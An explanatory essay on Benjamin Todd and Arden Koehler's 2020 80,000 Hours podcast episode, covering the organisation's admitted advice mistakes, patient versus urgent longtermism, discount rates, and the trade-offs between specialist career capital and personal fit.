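# Benjamin Todd and Arden Koehler on what 80,000 Hours might be getting wrong (2020), and what the organisation changed afterwards

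## 80,000 Hours and the mistakes it had admitted before September 2020

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do a lot of good with their working lives. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to help others most. Benjamin Todd founded it with the philosopher William MacAskill while Todd was a student at Oxford, and in 2020 he was its chief executive. On 1 September 2020 its podcast carried a 54-minute episode, *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), in which Todd talked with Arden Koehler, a researcher on the staff. In the first half, Todd distinguishes kinds of longtermism, roughly the view that the very long-term effects of our actions matter most. In the second half, he and Koehler discuss how the organisation's own advice might be mistaken.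 Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, told listeners that Todd's views were not the organisation's official positions. The staff had been writing up their mistakes since 2012, and much of what worried Todd in 2020 had already come up in those write-ups.

80,000 Hours is named after the estimated length of a career, at forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. In an 80,000 Hours oral history recorded in June 2022, Todd said that the students who started the project in 2011 named it High Impact Careers, which he hated. A helper suggested 70,000 Hours, after the opening line of a philosophy paper by MacAskill, but a friend of Todd's, a professor of poetry, preferred the rhythm of 80,000. That figure was also roughly right, and MacAskill changed his paper to match. The number also gives a reason to plan, since 800 hours of thought would be worthwhile if it could make a career one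 per cent better.

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had a team of about twelve, which ran four main programmes and did some headhunting. In its review of that year, the organisation counted 1.6 million visitors to its website and 15,000 podcast subscribers, up from 4,000. Its job board, a list of vacancies the staff recommended, drew 20,000 views a month. Advisers spoke one to one with 217 people, and 3,800 signed up to the waiting list. The same programmes were running in 2020, according to Todd's *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (2021). By November 2020, Koehler was head of the website.

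### The method and its vocabulary

The advice starts with what the world most needs, then turns to the person. In an earlier podcast episode, *#71* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), Todd said people should first decide which global problems are most pressing, then work out what is holding up progress on them and list careers that might help. They should then narrow the list by asking which of these careers suits them, and whether to train for it first or go straight in. Where they are unsure, he suggested small tests, such as talking to someone in the job or visiting a city for a week before moving there for a year. Todd usually recommends taking the option that would do the most good if it went well, keeping a backup plan, and reviewing it all about once a year.

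Problems come first because Todd thinks the differences between them are enormous. If one line of work does a hundred times as much good as another, ten years of it do as much good as a thousand years of the other. Most people expect much smaller differences. Todd recalled a survey in which respondents guessed that charities differ in effectiveness by a factor of about 1.5.

Four terms do much of the work in this advice. *Career capital* is anything that lets a person do more good later, and 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, a chapter of its career guide, lists skills, connections, credentials, character and savings. It comes in two sorts. Transferable career capital, such as skill at managing people, is useful in many careers. Specialist career capital, such as a knowledge of malaria, is useful in a few. (Older texts have "flexible" and "narrow" for the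 same distinction.)

*Personal fit* is how well a given person can expect to do in a given career, including the chance of outstanding success. Todd's example is someone who was choosing between consulting and a realistic chance of becoming a magician with a major television show in India, which no general list of good careers could include. The staff found the magician option more exciting because success would be rarer and more impressive, and the person would learn about the media and build an audience in a very important country.

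*Priority paths*, such as AI policy research, were the careers that 80,000 Hours recommended most strongly. The organisation measures its success by *plan changes*, which are career changes that it attributes to its own work. One example in the 2018 review is that of Cassidy, who had been a doctor for four years when she found the site's profile of medicine while googling how to have more impact. She moved into public health, got advice from two members of staff, and ended up working on biological risks at Oxford. She and the staff agreed that she would probably not have been there without 80,000 Hours.

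### What readers took from the advice

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* collects errors that the staff had recorded in their periodic reviews, starting with the review for June to November 2012. In an earlier version, the staff warned that the entries are a selection. Most of the early entries are about running a small charity: too many interns, too much outreach before anyone had tested the product, and a coaching backlog of more than a hundred people. Not many entries concern the advice itself until the 2014–15 review.

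The entries mix three kinds of mistake. The advice can be wrong, so that a reader who follows it exactly does less good than she could have. Readers can also misunderstand correct advice and act on something nobody meant to tell them. Finally, the advisers can misjudge how many people change careers because of them, which doesn't affect the quality of the advice but matters a great deal to a donor deciding whether to fund more of it.

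The first problem was a misunderstanding about *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. At an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2014, the staff of 80,000 Hours found that many attendees, who supposedly knew them best, saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. The staff had always thought that only a minority of people should do it. In their entry on the mistake, they wrote that the idea was memorable and the press loved it, but that they could have done a lot more to correct the impression.

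Todd's oral history puts more of the responsibility on the founders. The organisation began with a talk in February 2011 to twenty-odd people, about six of whom went on to make big career changes. MacAskill argued first that earning to give could beat working for a charity. Todd then suggested that government, research and advocacy might be better still, though he later joked that nobody remembered his half. That November the group took MacAskill's argument that bankers who donate could do more good than charity workers to the newspapers and the BBC, and journalists picked it up.

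The *replaceability* argument caused a related problem. If you turn down a job at a good charity, it hires the next applicant, so the good you would have done there is only the difference between what you and that person would achieve. Taken too far, this makes direct work look nearly pointless and a harmful job look acceptable, since somebody would do it anyway and you can donate the pay. The staff stood by many of their uses of the argument but rejected both of those conclusions. They admitted that some early articles had suggested them, and that they had not vigorously corrected the idea once it spread. They worried that some people had turned down jobs at high-impact organisations that they should have accepted. The argument is weakest when an organisation struggles to find good people, because the next applicant may be much worse or may not exist.

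The third admission in that review concerned personal fit, on which the staff had partly changed their minds. They had always thought it important to be good at one's job, but came to believe it mattered more than they had thought, mainly through conversations with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They had also said little about fit, so readers may have thought they cared about it even less than they did. Anyone who followed the earlier advice was giving fit too little weight. The staff also made smaller, plain errors. In early 2018, after talking to people in AI safety, they concluded that would-be researchers needed to be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. They later relaxed this to the top ten and said they were still unsure. In the meantime, some of the people they had advised in 2017 were following older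 recommendations.

The longest-running entry concerns career capital. At the end of 2017 the staff reported that engaged readers were heading for consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups, which the staff thought were rarely the best early choices for someone focused on the organisation's top problems. They now wrote that most such people should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school. They argued that specialist career capital is usually worth more than the transferable kind to someone who already knows which problem to work on, and that jobs that do good straight away often build excellent career capital as well. They added that in some priority paths it seemed to have become more valuable to have people now rather than a few years later, so long preparation would sacrifice more value.

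This entry's heading, "People misunderstand our views on career capital", is too kind to 80,000 Hours. The staff conceded underneath it that the career guide had put too much emphasis on flexibility, and that a ranking on the site had listed consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top. A reader who went into consulting because of those pages had understood them well enough. Todd told Wiblin that the concept might have sent him in the wrong direction too. He had turned down a job in finance to run 80,000 Hours before anyone there had thought of career capital, and he said he learned more and met more useful people at the nonprofit.

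The staff were slow to correct this misunderstanding because they had hundreds of pages of old material and the equivalent of two people working on content, one of them mostly on the podcast. They planned a clarifying article for January 2018. A year later they had drafted two long ones but published neither, because Todd lacked time to write. Meanwhile, the old article stayed up and drew criticism on the movement's online forum. They put a note at the top of it and admitted that they should have done so a year earlier. GreaterWrong (2019), a mirror of that forum, lists, under 12 November 2019, an 80,000 Hours article that asks readers to consider other options before committing to management consulting. The same month, Todd told Wiblin that this was still the misunderstanding most on his mind.

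In the 2019 review, the staff added that they had not made it clear enough that good jobs exist outside effective altruism organisations. Readers were focusing on a small number of roles at those organisations. The staff had already admitted that their phrase "talent gaps" caused confusion, and had started to refer to shortages of specific skills. They had also published a post about jobs elsewhere, but frustrated threads kept appearing on the forum. So they recorded podcast episodes on the subject and expanded the job board, almost entirely with vacancies outside those organisations. Misreadings like this one spread widely because so many people discover effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. In one survey, a quarter of those who first got involved in 2018 said they had first heard of the movement there.

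### How far the advice changed careers

The staff described their error about how many careers the organisation had changed at all as the most important mistake they found in 2019.

Until then, 80,000 Hours had scored each plan change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. The score was supposed to reflect both how much more good the person would now do and how likely the change was to happen anyway. In an appendix to the 2018 review, the organisation described a typical 100-point change as a move into a promising position in a priority path, made in significant part because of 80,000 Hours. By the end of 2018 it had recorded twenty of these, half of them that year, and one 1,000-point change.

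Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), went back to some of the people behind the top plan changes and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for it than the review had claimed, and Cotra estimated that the organisation's effect on the changes it tracked was half what the 2018 evaluation had reported. When the staff reassessed their records, five changes that had scored 100 or more failed the new standard. That is about a quarter of the top group, if all five were among the twenty-one on record at the end of 2018.

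Why should a more detailed question halve the answer? Take an invented case. A doctor moves into pandemic prevention, and for the next twenty years she does 10 units more good each year than she would have in medicine. Asked whether 80,000 Hours influenced her, she says yes, and 200 units go into the ledger. Asked what she would have done otherwise, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a friend would have pointed her to the same job that year. Failing that, she would have found it by herself three years later. So the advice had a 60 per cent chance of gaining her three years:

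0.6 × 3 × 10 = 18 units.

Even 18 is too high if those three extra years in medicine would have made her better at the new job. Reporting only that she was influenced assumes there was no chance she would have moved anyway, and any chance above zero lowers the figure.

The staff knew this in 2018 and already discounted changes for both possibilities, sometimes by 20 per cent or less and sometimes by 80 per cent or more. In 2019 they learned that the discounts had been too small, above all for people with ties to effective altruism, whose friends and colleagues there might well have led them to make the same changes without 80,000 Hours. They had also ignored the career capital that people would have gained while waiting, and had muddled their estimates of opportunity cost in a way that probably made the results look better.

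Advice can be useful to the person who gets it and still have a low counterfactual figure. In an example from the 2018 appendix, Sally makes a change worth 50 units after one group has spent 49 hours helping her and another has spent one hour. If she needed both groups, each can claim all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim any units, although both helped. The staff knew about this defect but had not found a better way to divide the credit.

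How much halving the estimated benefit would weaken the case for funding 80,000 Hours depends on which of its estimates one uses. In 2018, staff estimated that a typical 100-point change added at least one year of work on a top problem, about as valuable as a year of their own work, and took 0.45 years of staff time plus a relatively small sum of money to produce. At the low end, half that benefit would barely exceed the staff time. Donors and researchers had valued such changes at $1 million to $3 million each, and half that value would still be plenty to justify the funding, but staff warned of significant reasons to think this method was too generous.

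In 2019, the staff spent about one person's working year building two replacement methods for assessing plan changes. One applies set criteria to a wide range of plan changes. The other examines the most valuable ones in depth and no longer takes a person's own report of a changed career at face value. The staff wrote that the new system still seemed to miss a substantial part of the organisation's effect, and that rating the top cases still took many judgement calls. The public learned of this in April 2020, five months before Todd and Koehler's conversation, when 80,000 Hours published its 2019 review. The staff had prepared the review in November but held it back until some of their largest donors had replied (80,000 Hours, 2020).

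## The first half of the conversation: four kinds of longtermism

The mistakes that 80,000 Hours had admitted by April 2020 mostly concerned how readers should prepare to work on the problems it recommended. In the first half of his conversation with Koehler, Todd discussed when the moments that decide the long-term future will come, and whether anyone can tell in advance what they will be. The answers could change which problems 80,000 Hours recommended. Koehler and colleagues told listeners that this bonus episode was much more off the cuff than usual. Todd called the terminology undecided and often quite bad, and his numbers were rough guesses.

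### Trajectory changes and speed-ups

Todd uses "long term" to mean thousands or even millions of years, where most people would mean a few decades. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued for focusing on the long term in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He reasoned that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and that some actions we could take would alter our descendants' path by more than a ridiculously small amount. He concluded that the most important thing is to do what is best in expectation for that path.

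Todd said that nearly all researchers who focus on longtermism prioritise trajectory changes over speed-ups. A speed-up brings the same future forward, as when someone makes a discovery a few years early. A trajectory change makes the long-term future lastingly better or worse. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the two using a curve of how valuable the world is at each moment, with the area under the curve representing the value of the future. As an invented example, suppose civilisation will level off at 100 units of value a year and stay there for a million years. Reaching that level a year earlier adds at most 100 units, while raising the level by 1 per cent adds a million.

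Economic growth is hard to classify. It looks like a speed-up, but it might also help humanity get through a dangerous period faster, or leave people better equipped to deal with dangers. More technology could also create more risks. Todd mentioned a paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner models these effects and finds that growth probably lowers existential risk overall. Todd still doubted that promoting growth was among the best ways to lower it.

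### How Todd divides longtermists

Todd starts with timing. *Patient* longtermists think that the next few decades are no more decisive than later periods. As Koehler noticed, they can still think the present is dangerous if they expect the dangers to be just as great in a few hundred years, or expect people to understand those dangers better by then. Someone with this view might spend her career building a movement that will outlive her.

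*Urgent* longtermists expect decisive moments within their own careers, and Todd splits them by whether they know what those moments are. A *broad* longtermist doesn't know, so she might try to prevent war between great powers, because countries at war will struggle to cooperate against any danger, including one nobody has thought of yet. Todd saw something of this view in Ord's book *The Precipice*, which, as he recalled, ranks unknown risks second or third among existential risks.

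*Targeted* longtermists think they do know, and most of them have an existential risk in mind. Koehler imagined someone in charge of a bioweapons programme who could, at the right moment, prevent a catastrophe. Other targeted longtermists focus on a different trajectory change, which Todd thought was the least popular of his four positions. The main example is AI, because the way people design it might lock in a set of values for a very long time without any disaster. Todd suggested that handling AI well might secure 80 per cent of the future's possible value and handling it slightly worse might secure 79 per cent, a difference that is enormous if the future is as large as Beckstead thinks.

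Todd says people most often confuse broad and patient longtermism, perhaps because neither is defined by a particular danger. But broad longtermists want to make the next few decades safer, while patient longtermists mostly want to build up resources for people who will face the decisive moments later.

### What makes a time influential

Todd's discussion of decisive moments owes a lot to MacAskill's (2019) forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* MacAskill defines one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second, provided that the recipient spends it on direct work and doesn't invest it.

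Todd took three conditions from the post. A time must be *pivotal*, meaning that a lot depends on how events turn out. People must be able to affect the outcome, and they must be able to identify the opportunity. (MacAskill himself lists two, because he counts knowledge as part of the ability to act.) A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time and not an influential one. That example comes from a later paper, MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*

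Koehler asked how anyone could be both broad and urgent. If a time is influential only when we know enough to use it, she reasoned, then someone who can't say what the decisive moments are should be patient, however near they may be. Todd replied that the other two conditions could be strong enough to outweigh the missing knowledge. Koehler then suggested that people watching for the decisive moments might recognise them as they arrived, but Todd thought this sounded more like patience.

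Todd's reply is right but incomplete. MacAskill measures influence by the expected good that a unit of resources can do, so ignorance reduces it gradually. But a broad longtermist still needs to know what lowers many risks at once. Suppose one of ten dangers will prove decisive and nobody can tell which. Spending a sum of money on the right one would cut that risk by 20 per cent, so picking one at random gives an expected cut of 2 per cent. If spending the same sum on peace between great powers would cut each of the ten risks by 5 per cent, it would do more good, even though nobody knows which danger is decisive. But without decent evidence for the 5 per cent figure, Koehler's objection stands, and it may be better to keep the money until someone knows more.

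### The case for waiting

Much of the case for patience comes from Philip Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. He explained it in a March 2020 podcast episode, *#73 – Phil Trammell* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). At a 5 per cent annual return, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years. MacAskill calculates that if a fund's return is one percentage point above the growth of the world economy, the fund becomes seven times larger relative to that economy over the same period. And if civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries takes up only a tiny fraction of the future.

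Trammell uses land prices to show how cheaply a patient person can buy influence over the future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys the land and leases it out for a century pays only about 10 per cent of the price, after counting the lease income, to control it from then on.

Later donors are also likely to know more. Two hundred years ago nobody could have given bed nets to prevent malaria, since the nets didn't exist and doctors didn't know about germs. MacAskill argues that if you have a 60 per cent chance of using a unit of resources well and a later person has an 80 per cent chance, you should pass it on, and be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to do so.

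Other donors matter as well. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) considers a donor who cares more about the future than other funders of the same cause do, and who must account for how her spending changes theirs. In a 2021 version of this work, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, he found that in a variety of circumstances the patient funders invest everything they have for a long time before spending any.

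All this could still be wrong if the present offers unusually good opportunities, which MacAskill doubts. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that probability to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million, whereas a good randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 provides a factor of about three. In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability that ours is the most influential time at 0.1 to 1 per cent, and called those numbers very unstable.

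That argument proves less about spending than it seems to. Greg Lewis pointed out in a comment on the post that we don't need to know how we compare with people a million years from now if we can't send them any money. The relevant comparison is with the people we can reach, perhaps over the next thousand years. A century picked at random from the next ten has a one in ten chance of being the most influential of them, and ordinary evidence can shift a probability like that. MacAskill accepted that the narrower comparison is the relevant one, but replied that the usual reasons for thinking our time is special apply about equally well to the next few centuries.

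### The case against waiting

The main danger of waiting is that there may be nobody left to spend the money. If humanity is living through what Carl Sagan called the time of perils, able to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so, a fund that matures in 2220 could be useless. The fund would also come too late if people are about to build an AI whose goals, or whose owners' goals, settle the future for good. Todd first suggested that anyone torn between the two views should lean towards patience, since it keeps more options open. Koehler thought the opposite, because failing to act in time seemed the bigger mistake. Todd conceded that an existential catastrophe would be "the ultimate loss of optionality" and said he was unsure which view an uncertain person should favour.

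Even if humanity survives, war or revolution could destroy the fund, or later trustees could spend it on something else. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues about Benjamin Franklin, who left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest over a couple of centuries and then spend on schools. As Trammell remembered it, Philadelphia spent its share after about a hundred years, and Boston chose low-return municipal bonds. A man named Holdeen set up a trust to make his descendants rich in a thousand years. His children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would end up taking over the world, and the judge let them have the money. Trammell noted that foundations and religious institutions have lasted better than family trusts, though few of them have tried very hard to plan for a thousand years. These cases make the $17 million look optimistic, but a fund with a one in a hundred chance of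 lasting would still be worth $170,000 in expectation.

### The argument about discount rates

Todd gave another reason why uncertainty might favour patience, based on an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman. Koehler said she didn't follow the last step, which is easier to understand with numbers.

A discount rate is the rate at which a benefit loses present value the further away it is. At a continuous rate *r*, a benefit *t* years away counts for e^(−*rt*) of its full value. Suppose the right rate is either 1 or 5 per cent, with equal odds. It is tempting to average the rates and use 3 per cent. Weitzman averaged the discounted values instead, and then asked what single rate would give the same result:

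effective rate = −(1/*t*) × ln(½e^(−0.01*t*) + ½e^(−0.05*t*)).

For a benefit of 100 units, this gives:

| Years away | Value now at 1% | Value now at 5% | Average value | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5 | 60.7 | 75.6 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 36.8 | 0.7 | 18.7 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.7 | almost 0 | 0.3 | 1.1% |

After 500 years the 5 per cent case adds practically nothing, so the average is half the 1 per cent figure. Spread over 500 years, that halving takes very little off each year, so the effective rate is close to 1 per cent, the lowest rate in the example.

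This method raised a puzzle, because when Christian Gollier instead averaged how much money would grow by a future date, the effective rate rose over time towards the highest possible value. In the example, it would be 4.3 per cent after a century. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, showed that the two methods give the same rate once they also weight each outcome by how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to people in that case. This rate falls over time towards the lowest possible value. Their model is deliberately simple, as it assumes that the true rate becomes known just after the decision and then never changes.

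A low discount rate doesn't settle whether to spend now or later, because it gives more weight to everything in the far future, including most of the benefit of preventing extinction this decade. A donor also needs to know how fast her savings will grow, whether good opportunities will remain and how likely anyone is to survive to use them. In Gollier and Weitzman's model, the discount rate is the return on capital, so the case that dominates the valuation of the distant future is also the one in which savings grow most slowly.

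### What each view implies for spending and careers

Todd illustrated how far the views differ in practice by estimating what share of a pot of money one should spend on doing good each year. He thought Trammell's model would imply a couple of per cent if the next hundred years are unusually influential. A patient longtermist might spend about a percentage point less, and someone who thinks the next decade is special would spend around 10 per cent.

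Ignoring investment returns, spending 1 per cent a year would shrink a pot of 100 units to about 90 over ten years, while spending 2 per cent would leave 82 and 10 per cent would leave 35. With returns of 5 per cent, the first two pots would grow to about 147 and 133, while the third would still fall to 57. The main divide is therefore between people who expect a decisive decade and everybody else. Near the end of the episode Todd gave a wider gap, half a per cent for the patient against 4 per cent, so the exact figures should be treated as rough. He said even the most patient would spend something, because there may be a few really good opportunities now.

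These rates cover only direct work on problems. Todd counted movement building as an investment. In August, in *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, he had listed it as one of the main priorities for patient longtermists, along with saving money for future longtermists, global priorities research (which tries to identify the problems that matter most), and gaining career capital that helps with any of these. Targeted longtermists worried about existential risk would work on AI safety, biological risks, nuclear security and worst-case climate change. Broad longtermists might go into international relations, or try to design institutions that help countries provide things everyone needs.

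Koehler wondered whether the disagreement should affect career capital much, since a career lasts a few decades and patient and urgent longtermists disagree about centuries. Todd agreed that the difference was smaller than it first seems. Starting a PhD makes no sense if the decisive moment is coming next year, but if it is coming in 2090, an urgent longtermist has as much reason to study as a patient one. He thought the question would mostly matter to people already undecided about a further degree.

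In *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (December 2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt quoted Todd's figures of half a per cent and 4 per cent and objected to the idea that patient longtermists should save their money. Most longtermist spending goes on research, books, training and building a community, and he expected the best of it to bring in more people and money than the stock market would. Todd agreed that such spending could be investment, and had already said so to Koehler. But a listener who took "patient" to mean saving money could have missed a better investment.

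Max Daniel replied that a movement can't grow faster than the economy forever, so starting now may only make its period of fast growth come earlier. He concluded that early growth is still worthwhile if the people it attracts will later go wherever they are most useful, but much less so if it produces AI safety researchers who would never switch to another problem.

Urgency doesn't always mean spending at once, either. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a more recent Forethought podcast episode, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for holding most philanthropic money until AI begins to speed up its own development. They think investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers could let charities expand without hiring. They consider waiting because they expect a decisive period soon, though they think the case is much weaker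 for small donors.

### Where Todd stood in 2020

Todd leaned towards targeted longtermism focused on existential risk, with patient longtermism second. He gave only a little credence to each of the other two. He found Trammell's arguments powerful in some ways and was fairly convinced that our understanding will improve, but overall he favoured urgency somewhat over patience.

He had a first choice, but he said 80,000 Hours would be happy to see its readers spread across all four approaches, because nearly all longtermists would put some resources into each and differ mainly over the shares. He couldn't tell whether the community was too patient or too urgent. Many readers were young and still building career capital, and Open Philanthropy, the organisation's biggest funder, was saving much of its money, so the community was already doing a good deal of waiting.

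Todd was more willing to name a gap in broad longtermism. He thought many longtermists would find it reasonable to give it 10 per cent of the community's resources, and it was getting much less than a couple of per cent. This is consistent with his own low credence in the view, because when an approach gets almost nothing, the first few people to take it up can do a lot of good even if it is probably not the best one. Koehler objected that many people outside effective altruism already work on economic growth and on preventing wars. Todd granted that great-power conflict was not especially neglected. That weakens the case for the full 10 per cent, because the first few people had started work on it long before.

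## The second half: career capital, personal fit and the choice of problems

In the months before the recording, Todd had been looking for large mistakes in 80,000 Hours' advice. He told Koehler that giving too little weight to broad and patient longtermism might be one. In the rest of the episode, he raised three more doubts. The organisation might be pushing people to specialise too much, its lists might draw people away from work they would excel at, and it might be recommending the wrong problems.

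### Specialise or stay flexible

Most of the priority paths call for specialist career capital. Someone who expects AI safety to remain a top problem for decades might study machine learning, for example. Someone with no idea what will matter most in twenty years might become a journalist or a civil servant, since both can take up many causes. Todd thought that if this second approach is right, the main message of 80,000 Hours should be closer to "become really good at something". Success in one field tends to create opportunities in others and help people meet other high achievers.

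He tried to compare the two strategies aloud, then admitted that his explanation was "really hard to follow". It is easier on paper. Take a woman choosing a career today and look at her position in 20 years. There is a probability *p* that today's top problem is still the top one. Otherwise a new problem has overtaken it, which Todd calls "cause X". Let *S* and *G* be the good she does each year as a specialist and as a generalist if the problem stays on top, and *S′* and *G′* the same amounts if it doesn't. Specialising is the better choice when

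*p* × (*S* − *G*) > (1 − *p*) × (*G′* − *S′*).

Suppose the specialist does 10 units of good and the generalist 6 if the problem stays on top, while the specialist does 3 and the generalist 8 if it doesn't. Specialising gains 4 units in the first case and loses 5 in the second, so it is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If the specialist would instead do 5 units and the generalist 6 when the problem doesn't stay on top, specialising loses only 1 unit in that case, and *p* has to exceed just 1/5. She could then think it quite likely that she is training for the wrong problem and still be right to specialise.

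Koehler reduced the comparison to two questions: how well a specialist could switch to something else, and how useful general skills would be on the original problem. Todd added that it also matters how much more pressing cause X turns out to be, because a specialist can stay on the original problem. Suppose she can still do 10 units of good a year there. If cause X is 1.5 times as pressing, the generalist who moves to it does 9, and specialising was the better choice whatever the value of *p*. If cause X is ten times as pressing, the generalist does 60. Even if the specialist can switch and do 30, *p* must exceed 88 per cent for specialising to be the better choice. So the case for flexibility rests mostly on the chance that cause X turns out to be far more pressing than the original problem.

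Neither of them put a number on *p*. *The career and the community*, a 2019 blog post, hints at how fast the recommendations could change. Politics had become a recommended path, though it had not been one a few years earlier, and the post asks what else people were overlooking. That was a change in recommended careers, not problems, but either kind of change can leave a specialist with the wrong training. Todd also pointed out that people are unsure about themselves. Someone who doesn't know what sort of organisation she would like to work in has another reason to learn something she can use in many of them.

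For people who need both kinds of career capital, Todd favoured getting the transferable kind first, because they can still change direction afterwards. Koehler added that everyone would probably be a little less uncertain later. Todd replied that this was almost the debate between patience and urgency again.

He also argued that patient longtermists can specialise, because they already have priorities, such as movement building. He used to make the mistake of thinking that they needed transferable career capital because they don't know what the decisive moments will be. Broad longtermists have more reason to stay flexible if they hope to spot a decisive moment during their careers and switch to working on it. Koehler noted that they could specialise too, by becoming experts in international relations.

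The staff had worried less about recommending specialist careers because many priority paths have good back-up options. In the first example, a back-up that raises the specialist's 3 units to 5 lowers the required *p* from 56 to 43 per cent.

Todd's other argument for specialists concerned the effective altruism community as a whole. He thought 10,000 experts in many different fields would be more useful than 10,000 consultants at McKinsey, though he would want some of both. One person may specialise in the wrong problem and lose most of her advantage, but a large community can cover many fields, so some of its members will be ready whichever problem becomes important. This works only if they spread out, and a short list of priority paths encourages them to concentrate in a few fields. Todd's argument is therefore better support for specialists in fields that 80,000 Hours had not listed.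 The organisation had just published a longer list of other interesting careers, which partly addressed this, and Todd said many of those careers built more transferable skills.

He was still unsure which kind of career capital people should generally prefer. He guessed that specialising is well worth considering, because many of the highest-impact careers eventually require it and the gains look large. He also thought 80,000 Hours could perhaps emphasise transferable skills a bit more, and he was more excited about the civil service than about consulting.

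### Personal fit and the pull of a list

Todd's second worry was that people would take a recommended career and become pretty good at it when they could have been outstanding at something else. 80,000 Hours slightly pushed people towards economics, because an economics doctorate is useful for policy and for global priorities research. Todd imagined someone who only just succeeds as an economist but would have been amazing at psychology, which suited her skills or interests a little better. He thought the world would gain more from an innovative psychologist at the top of the field than from a slightly above-average economist.

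Koehler replied that it depends on how much better she would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an average economist does twice as much good as an average psychologist. A woman who would be 20 per cent better than the average economist would do 2.4 units of good in economics, against 1 for an average psychologist. She should choose psychology only if she would be more than 2.4 times as good as the average psychologist. That is hard in a job where most people achieve similar amounts, but much easier in research, if a few people there produce most of the important work.

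When Koehler asked why 80,000 Hours couldn't simply write more about fit, Todd said it already wrote quite a bit, but that a list of careers is more concrete and easier to remember than advice to consider your own circumstances. *The career and the community* describes a pattern in which people accuse 80,000 Hours of misleading them and the organisation replies by pointing to places where it had said the right thing all along. Without judging whether it had, the post argues that people also take advice from what those around them seem to admire, and that these implicit recommendations can be very strong. If so, another article about personal fit would have a limited effect on someone whose friends all want the same few jobs.

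Koehler wondered whether this was a problem, since schools and ordinary careers advisers have told people from about the age of eleven to start from their strengths. Perhaps, Koehler suggested, 80,000 Hours should overstate the needs of the world to compensate. Todd mostly agreed, but he worried that the most devoted readers might hear the correction too often.

Her defence holds for someone who reads two articles and leaves. But the devoted readers are probably also the most likely to change career because of the site, so an emphasis that suits the typical visitor could still be wrong for many of the people who act on it. Todd saw this as a general difficulty of writing for several audiences, and could suggest only adding more material on how to think through an individual situation.

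He suggested that readers picture the daily work of a particular job, which he thought even mainstream advice neglects, and ask whether they could stay motivated doing it. He also suggested an "energy audit", in which readers go through the last two weeks of their calendar, mark which activities gave them energy and which didn't, and look for ways to do more of those that did. The results can help them redesign their present job or work out what their strengths are.

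Todd also repeated his advice to talk to someone who does the work, since he thought people spend too long trying to predict their fit just by thinking about it. Koehler cited Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, where she had learned that the less you know, the easier it is to learn something useful. A student who knows almost nothing about being an economist could learn a great deal from half an hour with one. After that, the student can work through what 80,000 Hours calls the ladder of tests, starting with those that take the least effort and moving up to something like an internship if she is still unsure.

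These tests are sensible and take little effort, but they work best on careers a person is already considering. The student in Todd's example could talk to economists, enjoy an internship and do fairly well without finding out that she would have been a brilliant psychologist. The energy audit is more promising because it starts from the person rather than the list. None of these exercises is likely to show much about the chance of outstanding success, which is the part of personal fit that Todd cares about most.

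### What to work on if longtermism is wrong

Todd said the choice of problems was perhaps the most obvious thing 80,000 Hours could be wrong about. Longtermism was a very new philosophy, and he asked what the organisation would recommend if longtermism turned out to be mistaken.

One alternative to longtermism is *near-termism*, which favours well-understood ways of helping others a great deal today. Near-termists in effective altruism mostly work on global health and poverty, or on reducing factory farming if they think animal suffering is a pressing problem. But Todd wasn't sure he would become a near-termist if he gave up longtermism. He might instead adopt what he called *medium-termism* and think like a conventional economist, who counts costs and benefits over hundreds of years but discounts the later ones quite heavily.

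The two differ greatly from longtermism. If civilisation produces the same value every year for ever, a discount rate of 4 per cent a year makes its whole future worth 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 years of that value today. A longtermist who expects a million good years would count extinction as the loss of a million years of value, while the medium-termist would count it as the loss of 25. Extinction would still be a terrible loss for the medium-termist, but it would no longer outweigh everything else.

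This is why several problems on 80,000 Hours' list could stay there after the change of view. Todd could easily imagine working on climate change, because much of its damage would occur within a couple of centuries. Pandemics might also remain a top priority, since a bad one could kill huge numbers of people within a few years. He said the same of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because the risk might be large and fairly close.

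Economic growth would become much more attractive, because bringing progress forward by a year adds almost nothing to the value of a million-year future, but about 4 per cent if the future is discounted at 4 per cent a year. Todd said medium-termists might end up trying to speed up progress, and that he sometimes thought of the economist Tyler Cowen as a medium-termist.

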